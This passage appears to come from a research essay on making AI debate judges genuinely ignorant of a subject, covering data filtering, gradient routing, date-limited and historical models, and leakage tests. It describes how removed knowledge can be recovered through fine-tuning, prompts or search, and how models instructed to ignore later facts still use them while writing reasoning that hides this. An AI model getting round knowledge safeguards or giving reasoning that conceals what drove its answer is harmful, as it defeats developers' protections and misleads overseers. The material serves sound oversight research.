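These models may have too little medical knowledge to stand in for a layperson. When Rathi and Radford asked them medical questions that the public often searches for, their answers were less correct and much less coherent. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", a mistake few adults would make, and then repeated the last word over and over. An experimenter could filter out only specialist medicine, but that would require separating what a doctor knows from what a patient knows. These labels only separate medicine from everything else.

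The filtered models also distinguished poorly between areas of medicine. A linear probe on the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as one on the unfiltered models, but it did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A judge in the pellagra debate has to keep two vitamins and two diseases apart. Whether a filtered judge can do that from the transcript has to be tested in the debates.

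### Confining the subject to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on correct labels, but gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, tolerates some labeling errors. The developer trains the model on all the text, steers what it learns about the chosen subject into a small reserved set of weights, and deletes those weights after training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. In their main experiments, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each block of the network, along with 64 of its several thousand other internal units. What happens to a document during training depends on its label:

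- If it is clearly about the chosen subject, the model reads it with all its weights, but training changes only the reserved ones.
- If it is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are set to zero while the model reads it, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- If the label is uncertain, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.

The method differs most from a filter in how it handles unlabelled text. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish text. A filter that missed the same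 text would have let the model learn from all of it. Once the reserved weights have begun to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too.

They then used selective gradient masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, and compared it with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Masking made the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did, and it kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. It needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Fine-tuning the masked model on biology took 350 steps to restore the knowledge of an unfiltered model, the same as with the strict filter, compared with 325 for the weak filter and 50 for RMU. Some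 of that resistance may only reflect the masked model being slightly weaker overall, because its advantage over the weak filter disappeared late in fine-tuning when the researchers compared models of similar general ability.

Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to words from the removed subject. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by fitting an adjustment to the model's output scores before measuring the model's knowledge. Without a similar correction, a judge made this way might be biased against the right answer, as some unlearned models might. A filtered model has no deleted part, so it should not have this problem.

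Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later form of gradient routing, developed with AE Studio. The method adds neurons to every layer and groups them into modules, one for each subject. Text about virology, for example, can change only the virology module. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language, a single training run gives 16 versions of the model, because the developer can keep or delete each module. In models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data.

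A model that can run with or without its virology module would suit a debate experiment very well, because the two versions would make a matched pair of judges. So far, Anthropic has measured only how well the models predict text, and it calls the results preliminary. Nobody has reported how such a model answers questions or evaluates arguments.

### Ways the knowledge can get back in

Exclusion cannot guarantee ignorance, since a fact can reach the model through text that the filter missed, through neighbouring subjects or through later training.

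A model can learn a surprising amount from the little text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents, though its developers had meant to train it on English. When they flipped some of their own classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text compensates to some extent, because it removes nearly all of the medical text, and a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains.

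It is unclear whether this problem gets better or worse in larger models. Filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion weights, the largest size Rathi and Radford tried. They warn that the trend could reverse, because more capable models may learn a skill from the few examples that get through the filter. The models people would most like to use as judges are far larger than any in these experiments.

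Neighbouring subjects are harder to deal with. In the Wikipedia experiment, the weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model trained with the weak filter predicted biology better than the one trained with the strict filter. Some of the extra articles it read probably contained passages of biology, and others may have supplied facts from which it could infer more. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

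Knowledge that slips past the filter and knowledge the model infers from other texts call for different remedies. A stray sentence on what causes pellagra is a labelling error, and the filter should have caught it. But if the model combines facts from a chemistry text and a history of maize, no filter aimed at nutrition will stop it, and whether to try depends on whether a layperson could make the same inference. A judge could reasonably lose a chemist's knowledge that lime frees the niacin in maize and keep the fact that Mexican cooks soak maize in lime. Anthropic concedes that some knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly.

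Knowledge can also return after pretraining. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so developers train it further on instructions and conversations to make it useful. They often generate this material with other language models that were trained on the subject. If one of those conversations explains why millers add niacin to flour, the judge learns what the filter was meant to withhold. The same can happen during pretraining if the web text includes pages written by chatbots or the developer adds synthetic textbooks.

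The evidence on whether later training brings back an excluded subject is indirect but fairly encouraging. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to answer multiple-choice questions and to chat, and the filtered ones still did badly at medicine. O'Brien and colleagues used their word list to filter the extra multiple-choice training data in their experiment, and training on it added only two points. Neither experiment used the long post-training of a commercial chatbot, and nobody appears to have measured how much of an excluded subject that would bring back. The obvious precaution is to apply the same filter at every stage of training.

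Synthetic text can raise a model's score without teaching it any facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the unwanted papers with false information and added the results to the last stage of pretraining, hoping that wrong beliefs would make the true ones harder to learn. Instead, the filtered models' scores on the biology questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at guessing which answers sounded right. If a judge's naive accuracy rose after post-training, an experimenter would need the options-only check to tell better guessing from returning knowledge.

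### Filtered models that exist today

O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, including an unfiltered one and several filtered to different degrees. Experimenters can therefore use two judges with the same design and nearly the same training, one of which was trained without most of the text on the subject, a pairing that no unlearning method provides. The debates can use the WMDP questions, which come with expert answers.

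However, the models are weak, scoring about 44% on MMLU, compared with 65% for Llama-3.1-8B in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. They were trained on far less text than other models of their size and have had no chatbot training. Their training passages were at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and a debate with several rounds can easily run longer. If such a judge gained nothing from a debate, poor reasoning would be the most likely explanation, as it was for the small judges in earlier debate experiments.

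The two judges also differ little in what they know. On the 868 questions without obvious shortcuts, the formula implies that the unfiltered model knows about 24% of the answers and the strongly filtered one 13%. They would therefore differ on only about one question in nine, and the unfiltered model would also lack most of the knowledge that the filtered one lacks. With two options per question, their naive accuracies would be about 62% and 56%. An experiment with enough questions could detect that difference, but it could hardly show how debate helps an ignorant judge compared with an expert. Experimenters should also avoid the released versions that combine filtering with circuit breaking, because circuit breaking impairs a model's ability to use biology provided in the prompt.

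More capable filtered models exist. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, the open-weights family it released in August 2025, says that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The smaller model in the family, gpt-oss-20B, has served as a judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments on code. It reasons far better than the models from *Deep Ignorance*, although it often failed to check the critic's claims. OpenAI has not released an unfiltered version, and O'Brien and colleagues note that none of the large developers who mention such filtering say precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Anyone who wanted to use gpt-oss-20B as an ignorant judge in debates about virology would have to test for themselves what it does not know.

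## Do dates give a judge clean ignorance?

A model cannot have read about events that happened after its training ended. An experimenter who asks about such events gets a judge that lacks the answers, without having to alter the model. The ignorance is real if the experimenter knows when training ended, but it is rarely the kind that separates a layperson from an expert. A model trained only on old text can lack whole fields of later science, but existing models of this kind are weak and have learned some later facts by accident.

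### Telling a model what date it is

New events take time to accumulate, so some researchers instead tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this simulated ignorance with true ignorance, in which the model never learned the outcome. The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes of 201 questions were public before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the models, so every model had probably read them. The other outcomes came after January 2025, the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only what they could have known before 1 January 2023. If the models could obey, they should have forecast both groups of questions equally well.

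The Brier score measures how good a forecast was. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is

B = (*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions, against 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap, leaving the models at roughly 0.17 on the older questions, still far better than models that did not know the answers. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that setting aside heavily covered events is harder for models.

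Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. More than 98% of the written reasoning contained no explicit reference to anything after the pretended date, yet the forecasts were too good. The three models trained to reason wrote the cleanest explanations and had the largest remaining gap. A judge in a debate experiment could likewise cite the debaters' arguments, mention no outside knowledge, and still have picked the answer from memory.

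An earlier experiment helps to explain why instructions fail. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three large models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, then tested them on different kinds of later knowledge. When a question asked directly about a later fact, such as who was president, the instruction changed the answer about 82.5% of the time. It worked about 70% of the time for new meanings of words, but only about 19% of the time when the later fact affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if it were 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them has not happened yet. Models tended to answer 2021, failing to apply the cutoff to the pandemic's effect on the Games.

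The same difficulty can easily arise in a debate. A judge told to forget the cause of pellagra might decline to name niacin but still find the case for thiamine oddly weak.

Better prompts help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the model first restate its pretended cutoff, then recall relevant facts with their dates. On questions about indirect effects, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 66% of the time, up from 51%. They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether certain historical events had ever happened, with the pretended date set at or before each event. The right answer was always no. Correct answers rose from 72% to 90%, which still leaves a tenth wrong on about the simplest possible test of this kind.

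Other researchers use more than a prompt. *TEMPO* (2026) describes training that teaches a model to respect a date, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim a model makes and has it rewrite answers that rely on later information. These are sensible ways to clean up what a model writes. But *TEMPO* reports the share of claims that cite later information, and a model's choice can reflect later knowledge even when its writing cites none. A judge trained this way would need the tests for suppressed knowledge described earlier.

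### Are the later questions just harder?

The comparison between simulated and true ignorance has a weakness, because the questions the models could not have known about were also later ones, and 2025 may have been harder to predict than 2023. Li and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence against this possibility.

The best one uses questions about the last quarter of 2024. That quarter came after GPT-5.1's training cutoff, in September 2024, but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136, which are the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the true outcome a probability of about 55% and 63% respectively. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21, so its lead on the 2024 questions is not simply due to better forecasting.

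A rough calculation turns the difference into a share of known answers. Suppose a model is certain of a share *k* of the outcomes and always right about them, and has an average score of *b* on the others. Its overall score is then

B = (1 − *k*) × *b*.

With *b* at 0.204, a score of 0.136 implies that *k* is about one third. A judge that knew a third of the answers and guessed between two options on the rest would have a naive accuracy of 67%, well above what an experimenter wants.

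Both of these models' scores also got abruptly worse at their own cutoffs, rising by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek at January 2025. If the world had become harder to predict, both should have got worse at the same time. Human forecasters found the two groups of questions about equally hard. Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one, counting only forecasts from each question's first two weeks.

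The human comparison does not account for how far ahead the model has to forecast. A model that follows the instruction to pretend it is January 2023 must look at most 16 months ahead on the older questions, but at least two years ahead on the newer ones. This would make the newer questions harder for the model, while the human forecasters had no such handicap. The late-2024 comparison avoids this problem because both models answered the same questions, but it involves only two models. Overall, the evidence that instructed models use later knowledge is strong, but the 48% figure is less certain.

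### When a model's knowledge really ends

An experimenter who wants true ignorance needs to know the judge's cutoff, and the date its developer publishes is only a rough guide. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites *Dated Data* (Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, 2024) for the point that a model's reported and effective cutoffs differ. The effective cutoff is the date at which the model's knowledge of a subject runs out, and it can be earlier or later than the reported one.

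A model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one because people go on writing about an event for years. A training set collected a month after the event contains only a small share of the texts that will eventually mention it. Web data also contains many old copies of pages. If a model is trained on ten copies of an encyclopedia article from before a change and one from after it, it may well learn the old version.

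A model's effective cutoff can be later than its published one because developers keep training it after pretraining, on conversations and examples that may mention newer events. A developer may also update a model without changing its name, or connect it to a search engine. Any of these can spoil an experiment by giving the judge information from after its published cutoff. An effective cutoff earlier than the published one does no harm to questions about later events, but it weakens any comparison with older questions that the judge is supposed to be able to answer.

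An example in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* shows how blurred the boundary is. Asked whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 45%, citing a report of 25 November 2024 that a 60-day deal was close. Li and colleagues present this as true ignorance, but the ceasefire began two days after that report, and they list the model's cutoff as January 2025. If the training data covered the last months thinly, the model may have read about the negotiations but little or nothing about their result. The question may also have come with background text that mentioned the report, or the model may have made the report up. Li and colleagues also give two different cutoffs for DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2024 and January 2025.

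Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff does not reliably establish the date. David Duvenaud, who helped develop a model trained on old text, says that as far as his team can tell it cannot work out its own cutoff, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable*. A better method is to ask the judge about events from each month and see when its accuracy falls. The sharp drops that Li and colleagues found suggest that the published cutoffs for their two models were about right, but they grouped the questions by quarter, so their results would not show an error of a month or two. Leaving a gap of several months between the published cutoff and the first question is a simple precaution.

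The experimenter also has to establish when anyone could first have known the answer to a question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) calls text written after the date of a forecast but before the model's training cutoff "bridge" data. Such text can reveal an outcome even if the question itself never appeared online. An article on the cost of rebuilding southern Lebanon, for example, might imply that the ceasefire had happened. Writing new questions about old events therefore gives no protection.

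### What recent events can and cannot test

Besides an ignorant judge, a debate needs debaters who know the answer. The experimenter can give them news reports that the judge does not see. This essentially repeats the hidden-article experiment and has the same limits, since the debaters know only what is in the documents. Alternatively, the debaters can be newer models whose training covers the event. They will usually be more capable than the judge as well as better informed, and the experimenter can't separate the effects of ability and knowledge. Training copies of the judge on later news would come closer to keeping ability equal, though the copies would have to learn the subject well enough to argue about it.

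A judge with a search engine can look up the answer. Restricting the search to old pages doesn't reliably prevent this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* reports that newer content gets through date filters when a page's recorded date is unreliable.

A judge can also guess many outcomes from earlier trends. Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, in June 2025. The model reckoned that about one country signed each month. If signings occur at random at that rate, the probability of at least one in a given month is

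1 − e^(−1) = 63%.

The model's estimate was 67%, and no country signed. The estimate was reasonable and the model had no information about the outcome, but as a debate judge it would have started out clearly favoring one side.

The average scores do not rule out a good deal of such guessing. The models' 0.24 on the newer questions looks close to the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Yet a forecaster who is always 60% confident, and right 60% of the time, scores

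0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

So a judge with no knowledge of the outcomes might still have a naive accuracy of 60% or more. Always answering "no" would score even higher on a question set where most of the correct answers are "no", which is common when questions ask whether something dramatic will happen.

It is better to write questions whose two options look equally plausible beforehand, such as which of two similar companies grew faster, and to keep those on which the judge's probabilities are close to even, whether or not its slight preference is right. Discarding every question the judge guesses correctly would leave only surprising outcomes, and the judge would then tend to favor the wrong answer, as an over-suppressed model does.

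The harder problem is that a judge that lacks new facts seldom lacks the expertise to assess them. A judge that doesn't know who won an election still understands elections, so it has everything it needs once a debater quotes a trustworthy report of the result. Questions about recent research may suit the test better, because the debaters could argue about methods and mechanisms, but a model that has read every medical textbook and missed last month's trial is like a doctor who is behind on the journals. The debate could show how well specialists judge a new claim in their own field, which is very different from how well a patient judges doctors.

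Questions about recent events also become unusable for judges with later cutoffs. Li and colleagues' questions cover 2023 to 2025. *TEMPO* gives the cutoff of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as about February 2026, so that model's training data may include the answers to all of them. Comparing several judges requires events from after the latest of their cutoffs, and the most capable judges tend to have the latest cutoffs, which leave the fewest questions. Using an older judge keeps the questions usable, but its abilities fall behind those of the debaters that people want to test.

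### Models with a different cutoff for every year

Choosing the cutoff in advance avoids some of this waiting. For testing trading strategies, economists have built series of models, each trained only on text from before the end of a given year. A strategy tested on 2016 prices will look better than it is if the model choosing the shares was trained on text about 2017. Economists call this lookahead bias, and a judge that has memorized the answer has the same fault.

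*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such series. TiMaGPT is twelve small models, each trained from scratch, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. ChronoGPT, the best-known of what its developers call chronologically consistent models, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Kelly, Schwab and colleagues compare ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, another finance series, with larger models of their own. Their largest, PIT-4B, has 4 billion weights, compared with ChronoGPT's 1.5 billion. They trained it on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, and saved a copy each time the data reached the end of a year, from 2013 to 2024.

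The saved copies suit a debate experiment because the 2016 copy can judge questions about 2017 while the 2017 copy judges the same debates. The two have the same design and share all their training up to the end of 2016. The 2017 copy's extra year of training may make it read slightly better, but that should matter little late in the series. Because the events are years old, there are plenty of settled questions to choose from, and they can be reused indefinitely with these judges. Newer models, which will know a great deal about what happened, can serve as debaters.

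The dates of the training text are unusually trustworthy because it comes from Common Crawl, an archive that copies web pages at known times. A copy made in 2016 cannot mention events of 2017, so Kelly and colleagues describe their models as free of leakage by construction. The safeguard is weaker for the later training on instructions, which used recent collections of examples, many of them machine-written. Kelly and colleagues removed examples that referred to events after the cutoff and also filtered by length and language, leaving 660,000 of 742,000 examples. An example can reflect later knowledge without mentioning any event, so anyone using the fine-tuned version as a judge should first test it on questions from the following year.

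These models still can't provide a judge that lacks knowledge of an established subject. Even the 2013 copy was trained on text about pellagra, and excluding that text by date would require a cutoff several decades earlier.

### Models that stop before the discovery

Researchers established only in 1937 that nicotinic acid, now called niacin, prevents pellagra. A model trained on text from 1930 or earlier should lack this fact, as well as the explanation of why maize cooked with lime protects people, which came later still. It would also lack the words "niacin" and "thiamine", so the debaters would have to say "nicotinic acid" and "vitamin B1". But the judge would never have learned the answer, the supporting facts or much of the surrounding science, so it would not need unlearning to remove them.

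The largest model of this kind so far is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026. *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. The developers chose that cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

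They also trained a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on modern web text. The two are less closely matched as judges than models that differ in only one subject, because the modern twin also knows about everything else since 1930 and writes in a different style. The Hugging Face page *talkie web 13b base hf* offers what seems to be a copy of the twin, though its description repeats the claim that the model was trained only on pre-1931 text. Anyone who downloads it should check which model it is.

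Other historical models have different cutoff dates. TypewriterLM, from Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion weights and trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. The Ranke-4B models have 4 billion weights each, and *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that their cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946. Two Ranke-4B models with cutoffs on either side of 1937 would make a closer pair for the pellagra debate than talkie and its twin, if the later one had trained on enough medical text to learn the answer.

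Such a model has a real gap in expertise, but it still differs from a modern layperson. It may believe things that doctors of its time believed and people no longer do, and those beliefs would bias its judgments.

### How later facts get into old text

The common dating error on web pages makes old text look new, but library scans often have the opposite error, which puts the answers in a judge's training data. The Decoder, in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*, gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has an updated preface. A catalogue may also record the wrong year, or an editor may have added footnotes long after the author died. Converting scans to text can add to the problem, as Levine and colleagues found that newer systems based on modern AI models tend to insert modern facts into the old pages they transcribe.

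Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text with a classifier trained to recognise anachronistic documents from short sequences of words, but it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion weights had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, which date from 1933 onwards. The 13-billion version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder reports that when someone asked this version directly whether a second world war was coming, it answered that this was unlikely. One ignorant answer is therefore not enough to show that a model of this kind lacks a fact.

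To measure the leakage, Luo and colleagues took historical events from Wikipedia's timelines and asked each model what the event was and when it happened. Another language model marked the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed standard didn't require the year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff: strict, relaxed | Events after the cutoff: strict, relaxed |
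|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before chat training | 1930 | 2.9%, 8.8% | 0.0%, 0.3% |
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5%, 53.3% | 0.0%, 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, before chat training | 1913 | 0.9%, 6.1% | 0.0%, 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 6.2%, 20.3% | 0.1%, 0.6% |

The figures in the last column are reassuringly low (for the chat version of talkie, 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025), but the test would miss a good deal. Talkie gave full answers about only a third of the events that its training data should have covered, so its failure to describe an event is weak evidence that the event was absent from that data. A fact that appeared only on a handful of misdated pages would be especially hard for it to recall. A debate judge has an easier task, because it only has to recognise the right option.

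Another measure doesn't depend on recall. The experimenter gives the model a description of an event and calculates how surprising the text is:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes.

Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in other historical models, beginning shortly before each cutoff, while a modern Llama model stayed roughly flat. These rises show that the cutoffs are real, but they can't rule out leaks, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because an average over hundreds of events would barely change if a few of them had leaked into the training data. Some of the surprise may also come from unfamiliar words rather than unfamiliar facts.

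Two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, came from volumes that the filter had wrongly accepted. The catalogue dates a single book by its year of printing, but it dated these volumes by the year their series began. A 1940 volume of *The Lancet*, a medical journal founded in 1823, would therefore count as a text from 1823.

This is about the worst kind of error for a judge that is supposed to lack modern medicine, because new findings appear in journals and many leading journals are old. Luo and colleagues' test might not detect it, because the test uses events from general timelines. An experimenter should write separate questions on the subject of the debates and also run some of the internal and relearning tests. For the pellagra debate, it would also be worth searching the training text, if the developers have released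 it, for "nicotinic acid" near "pellagra".

Training a historical model to converse can also introduce modern knowledge. There are no chat transcripts from 1930, so Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the higher-rated ones, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this shapes talkie's behaviour in modern ways, and the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the style of internet lists after the training.

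The rater can pass on a fact without stating it. If talkie guesses several answers to a question and the rater prefers the true one, training makes that answer more likely. The table can't show whether this happened. Talkie's relaxed score on later events tripled after chat training, but its score on earlier events rose sixfold, so it may just have become better at stating facts it had already learned.

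Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM. They built every answer in its instruction data from a historical passage, using only words in that passage and a short list of common ones such as "the" and "this". This removes one source of modern facts but makes the model somewhat less capable. It did not clearly reduce leaks of modern knowledge on their test, presumably because the remaining leaks came from pretraining.

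### How well can these models judge?

A date-limited judge must still be able to follow an argument. Nobody appears to have tested one on debates, so the available evidence comes from standard tests. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. ARC consists of school science questions, divided into an easy set and a challenging set. Random guessing gets about 25% of the answers right on each.

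| Model | Text ends | Weights | HellaSwag | ARC, easy | ARC, challenging | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 36.1% | 43.3% | 27.9% | Luo and colleagues |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8% | 55.8% | 35.6% | Luo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 65.9% | 77.4% | 51.6% | Luo and colleagues |
| ChronoGPT | 2024 | 1.5 billion | 43.9% | 52.5% | 29.5% | Kelly and colleagues |
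| DatedGPT | 2024 | – | 53.2% | 52.0% | 34.7% | Kelly and colleagues |
| PIT-4B | 2024 | 4 billion | 72.2% | 54.4% | 35.1% | Kelly and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-4B | No date limit | 4 billion | 76.0% | 81.8% | 54.9% | Kelly and colleagues |

Kelly and colleagues took DatedGPT's scores from its developers' paper, and the two teams may have run the tests differently, so small differences between rows mean little. But none of the date-limited models comes close to a good modern model with 4 billion weights on school science, and even modern models of that size are weak by current standards.

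Some of the gap between talkie and its modern twin comes from talkie not knowing about later inventions, rather than from weaker reasoning. The gap roughly halved when Levine and colleagues removed the test questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and on work with numbers, which is encouraging for using a historical model as a judge.

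The style of the text also affects how well a model does. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite a sample of HellaSwag questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the style of prose from before 1800. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66% to 54%, TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%, and talkie's barely changed, at 52%, which put it close to Qwen's. An experimenter who shows talkie a debate in modern English may therefore be measuring its trouble with the language. It would be fairer to have the debaters write like people in 1930, although they would need to avoid anachronisms that reveal which side has modern knowledge behind it.

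The rest of the gap probably comes from the training text. Text from before 1931 has to be transcribed from paper, and software makes many mistakes with old print. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues are building a better transcription system that avoids introducing modern facts.

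The finance models avoid the transcription problem because they learn from web pages, and Kelly and colleagues argue that most of their remaining gap is due to scale. That explanation fits PIT-4B's HellaSwag score better than its other results. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage the model has just read, PIT-4B scored 63% and Gemma-3-4B 79%, while always answering yes would score about 62%. BoolQ is closer than HellaSwag to a debate judge's task, and on this evidence PIT-4B may hardly be able to answer questions about what it reads.

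PIT-4B also has trouble following instructions. After fine-tuning, it averaged 31% on a test of simple, checkable requests, such as keeping to a length limit. ChronoGPT's instruction-trained version scored 25%. An experimenter could work around this by comparing the probabilities the judge gives the two answers instead of asking it to write a verdict. But PIT-4B can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, the same as the models from *Deep Ignorance*, while TypewriterLM can read 8,192.

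Better historical models may follow. Levine and colleagues said in April 2026 that they were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. It does not appear to have been released by early October. They also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a judge could probably follow the argument about lime. It would also be better at recalling whatever had leaked into its training text, so the checks on its ignorance would have to improve too.

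## What happens to the ignorance once the judge reads the debate?

A debate about pellagra contains much of the knowledge that the experimenter removed from the judge. Within a page, one debater has named niacin, linked it to the disease and explained what lime does to maize. The judge may learn these facts from the transcript, as a layperson would. If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, the transcript may instead revive it, and the judge will recognise the right answer without needing the argument. Or the judge may be unable to understand text on the subject, so no debate could help it. All three judges can have a naive accuracy of 50%, so a test before the debate does not distinguish them.

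### Learning the facts from the text

Learning is easiest to see in filtered models, because they have very little suppressed knowledge to revive. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use the missing biology when it appeared in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts from the unwanted papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had to have a single right answer that experts would know without reading the abstract. For non-experts, the question had to be hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

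The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may be because the best answers combine what a model reads with what it already knows. A layperson would have the same disadvantage compared with a biologist when both read the same abstract.

The ability to use information in the prompt is a weakness in a safeguard, because anyone who connects a filtered model to a search engine can give it the biology that the developers withheld. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat the open-book test as an attack and recommend adding other defences. But a debate judge needs this ability. A model that could not understand biology even in its prompt would be safer to release but useless as a judge. Reading a transcript also leaves the model's weights unchanged,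 so the judge starts each debate equally ignorant, which no human judge can do.

The open-book test is much easier than judging a debate, because the abstract contained the answer and nothing in the prompt contradicted it. In a debate, one side argues for something false. The result shows that a filtered model can look up unfamiliar biology, but not that it can choose between two conflicting accounts of it.

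### Reviving what unlearning left behind

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a prompt can undo even perfect unlearning. They imagine a model that understands a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. The developer removes every trace of the tiger, but the model keeps "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and X the removed material, the claim is that

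M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X).

With the right prompt, the unlearned model responds to the material much as the original did. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this but damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

This is an argument about what prompts can do, and the paper contains no experiments. As Shumailov and colleagues point out, the argument also applies to a model that never learned about tigers, so a successful explanation isn't evidence of suppressed knowledge. The model may simply have learned a new idea by building it from familiar ones. A judge therefore needs to keep the familiar ideas that explanations draw on. For example, a debater can explain what niacin does only if the judge still understands food, illness and what it means to lack something.

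We can be sure that suppressed knowledge has returned only if the model produces a fact that the prompt did not supply. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that comes close to meeting this condition, based on the hypothesis that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from the key words in a question. The researchers took questions that the original model had answered correctly, identified the words it had relied on, and emphasised those words in the prompt for the unlearned model. This recovered about twice as much of the "unlearned" knowledge as sampling the model's answers at random. Emphasising words in the question reveals very little about the answer, so most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the weights.

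Debaters also stress the words that matter, and may repeat them over several rounds. If that restored the judge's knowledge of the link between niacin and pellagra, the judge would side with the honest debater however good the argument was. The results would then overstate how much debate helps a layperson.

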